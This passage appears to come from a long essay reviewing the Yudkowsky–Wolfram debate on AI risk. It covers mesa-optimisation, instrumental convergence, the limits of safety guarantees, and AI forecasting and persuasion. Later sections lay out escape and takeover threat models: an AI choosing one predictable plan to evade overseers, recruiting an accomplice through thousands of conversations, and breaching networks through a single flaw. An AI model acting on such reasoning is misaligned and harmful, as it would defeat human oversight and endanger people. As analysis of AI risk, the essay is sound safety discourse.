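The discussion became more productive in its last two hours, when Wolfram began asking where an AI's unwanted goals would come from. Developers adjust a neural network's parameters until its behaviour on the training examples is good enough, rather than writing its goals line by line. Many different internal procedures could produce that behaviour. One of them might be a search for ways to reach some goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, which AI safety researchers call mesa-optimisation. The usual analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, partly by giving them a desire for sex, but contraception later let people satisfy that desire without having children.

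Wolfram found it plausible that training would leave an AI with at least one goal nobody intended, but he doubted that a goal picked at random would be lethal on average. He drew an analogy to mollusc shells, which come in almost every shape that their simple rules of growth allow, and each shape has some place in its environment. He suggested that AIs with all sorts of goals might have places too.

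Yudkowsky's answer relies on what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and an AI that has been switched off can reach almost none. So AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to take resources that people need and to stop people from interfering. The comparison with mollusc shells is weaker than it looks, because molluscs with differently shaped shells don't become better at having those shapes by taking over the ocean.

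But the argument has a gap too. Suppose an AI has to produce one working design for a power station. If it aims only for a 99 per cent chance of success, it may stop once it gets there. If it tries to make the chance as high as possible, it will always have more to do, such as building spare computers or guarding against people who might change their minds. Yudkowsky's argument requires training to produce AIs of the second kind, or something close to it. That may happen, since developers reward success and seldom reward stopping early, but it doesn't follow from high intelligence alone. Wolfram ended by asking Yudkowsky for a firmer version of the argument, because they didn't share the intuitions that made it seem obvious.

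Listeners disagreed about whether the four-hour conversation was worthwhile. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk*, a blog post published the day after the episode, called it long and rambling but much better than expected, since both men worked hard to understand each other. The post estimated that the material on computation and AI risk would fit into about 2,000 words. In the discussion of *AI 90 The Wall*, an AI newsletter, one listener defended Wolfram's constant questioning as a scientist's way of learning and said it shouldn't be mistaken for his beliefs. The reply was that a responsible scientist would have prepared before debating an expert in public for four hours. Both comments seem fair. Wolfram raised several objections that Yudkowsky had answered in print years before, but he also followed the argument about stray goals further than one would expect of someone who had already made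 up his mind.

### AIs as a second nature

Wolfram expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AIs because the AIs are cheaper, do better in tests, or have to act too fast for people to be involved. He thinks much will then happen for reasons nobody understands, as people already experience with the weather. A civilisation of AIs would be like a second natural world, with its own regularities and surprises, perhaps including "some strange AI analog of a hurricane or an ice age". In his view, all we could do is arrange human civilisation so that such events don't fundamentally matter to it.

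Wolfram has kept to this view. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future* reports a talk in which he answered the fear of living under forces we don't understand by saying that we have done so before, with nature. He also reissued the 2023 essay as an ebook in summer 2026.

The comparison with nature is less reassuring than it sounds, partly for reasons Wolfram gives himself. People and their ancestors evolved alongside nature for billions of years and developed senses and habits suited to its regularities, while AIs are new. Nature also seems to be in a rough equilibrium, which may not be true of AIs. He suspects that AIs trained on human behaviour could inherit a "drive to win", perhaps against us. He also concedes that nature could wipe us out, as it has the great majority of species that ever lived.

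Wolfram expects that in the long run many AIs will hold one another in balance, for the same reason he rejects a single "apex intelligence". But a balance among powerful parties doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. Several nations hunted whales in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and none controlled the oceans. Their competition made things worse for the whales, because a fleet that held back left more for its rivals. People would be safer among competing AIs if some of those AIs cared about or needed them, but the balance alone doesn't guarantee either.

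Wolfram sometimes sounds as if the outcome hardly matters. In a later interview with The Trajectory, *In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist?*, he argued that ideas such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may not extend beyond the present human context. Even if that is true, the people who would die live in that context, so these ideas still apply to them. He is more practical in his 2023 essay, where he twice gives "not going extinct" as an example of something people care about and says they will have to keep acting to secure it.

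### Why there can be no general guarantee

Irreducibility also makes AI harder to control. Wolfram wrote in 2023 that nobody can set up rules that ensure an AI will "never do anything bad" if the behaviour of the AI or its surroundings is irreducible. Surprises will always be possible. The only systematic way to avoid them is to keep the system simple enough to predict, which means giving up much of what makes computation powerful.

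The mathematics behind this is Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. If printing that symbol is the forbidden act, no safety checker can work for all programs. But the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular program. If a Turing machine's table of rules contains no instruction to print the symbol, the machine will never print it, however complicated its other behaviour. Engineers who want guarantees can try to build systems whose design makes the important property visible in the same way.

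The practical obstacle is different for neural networks. In 2023 Wolfram pointed out that data usually passes through a network once, from input to output, and that such a shallow computation can't show irreducibility. A chatbot escapes this limit, at least in principle, because it reads its own output before producing the next word. But even for a single pass, there are too many possible inputs to check them all. If a model has 50,000 possible words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different inputs that are 100 fragments long. And nobody knows how to find "harm" in a network's parameters the way one can find a symbol in a table of rules.

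Testing helps, but only covers cases people think of. Wolfram asks what an AI in charge of part of the world would do after an earthquake unlike any before it, and answers that we basically won't know until it happens. His small Turing machine that halts on every input up to 41 and runs forever on 42 illustrates the problem well.

Wolfram is less careful about the definition of alignment. In an interview quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Joe Walker suggested that computational irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible, and Wolfram agreed. But irreducibility doesn't imply this, because a property can have an exact definition even when no general method can tell which programs have it, as with "this program eventually halts". Wolfram went on to explain that we could ask AIs to behave as people do, but most of us would object that people behave badly, and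 would ask AIs to behave as people aspire to. As he wrote in 2023, different people and cultures have different aspirations. That is a real difficulty, but it would exist even if no computation were irreducible.

Wolfram proposes an "AI constitution", a set of principles for AIs written as far as possible in precise computational language. He also lists its weaknesses. Nobody could foresee all its consequences, and AIs that ran everything on their own would follow it even where the people who wrote it would call the result a bug. People can patch human laws when this happens, but they might no longer be able to patch the AI constitution. Wolfram adds that there was never any proof that human leaders wouldn't do something crazy, and history suggests that they often do. That is true, but an AI could make many copies of itself and work without rest, which a human leader can't do.

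Irreducibility therefore creates more difficulty for the people overseeing an AI than for the AI. The overseers want to establish something that holds in every situation the AI might meet, and irreducibility tends to prevent this. An AI that wanted to escape their control would need only one plan that worked, and it could choose one whose outcome was easy to predict. Wolfram's 2016 answer used computational equivalence to make superintelligence seem less plausible. The same ideas, applied to safety, give good reason to worry about any AI capable enough to do serious harm.

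### Whether a few abilities would be enough

Serious harm doesn't require a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, one that surpasses people in virtually all domains. An AI that could break into most computer systems might be dangerous even if it wrote bad novels and couldn't recognise a joke. The danger therefore depends less on whether intelligence is a single quantity, which Chollet and Yudkowsky, among others, debate, than on how far AI could surpass people in the few abilities that give an agent power over others.

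Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there is often very little room for AI to outperform trained people. They accept that computers are far better than people at chess, but think few real-world tasks are like that. In many other tasks, chance causes some error that nobody can remove, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests.

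A standard way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, shows what they mean by unavoidable error. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the chance of an event, given everything the forecaster can know, is *p*, and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

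When events have a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 60 per cent can expect to score 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, can expect 0.21. The perfect forecaster's score is only slightly better because nearly all the error comes from chance.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose somebody with better information can tell that half of these events have a 90 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent. The best expected score then falls to 0.17. An AI that reads far more than any team could, or notices patterns that people miss, might lower the limit too. Forecasters who treat today's best human score as the limit are guessing how much more could be known.

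Small advantages can also add up. A forecaster who wins 53 per cent of even bets shows little noticeable skill in a single bet, but has about a 97 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,000 independent bets of the same size. An investor or a general who makes many decisions could gain a great deal from a difference that looks negligible on a chart of forecasting scores.

An AI won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction, but not enough to refute it. The winner of a large tournament has usually been lucky as well as good. The prediction was also mainly about teams, and the average of many forecasts is often better than nearly all of the individual ones, so an AI can come first among individuals without beating the group. Several more wins, or a clear lead over the combined human forecast, would be much stronger evidence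 against the prediction.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The canvassers were therefore not close to the limit of what persuasion can do in that setting.

Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to this sort of evidence a year earlier. They discussed tests in which an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord. Persuading them to do so is little evidence that an AI could talk them into something dangerous. The objection also applies to the canvassing result, which therefore doesn't refute their second prediction, about people acting against their own interests. But their broader claim that skilled people are already near the limit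 of persuasion looks considerably weaker.

A dangerous AI also probably wouldn't have to talk anyone into acting against their own interests. It could offer a laboratory technician good money for a job that seemed harmless, or tell a politician truthfully that a certain policy would win votes. An AI can also hold a very large number of conversations at once, so it could still succeed after failing with almost everybody. If it needed only one accomplice and each person had a one in a thousand chance of agreeing, 5,000 conversations would give it more than a 99 per cent chance of finding one.

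Hacking has the same structure, because an attacker usually needs only one way in. If an attacker has a 0.05 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each of a network's 1,000 machines, the chance of getting in somewhere is about 39 per cent. For an attacker ten times as likely to find a flaw in each machine, it is over 99 per cent. The headroom here comes from other people's mistakes, and defenders can shrink it. If they use an equally capable AI to find and repair nine in ten flaws before the attack, the better attacker's chance falls back to about 39 per cent.
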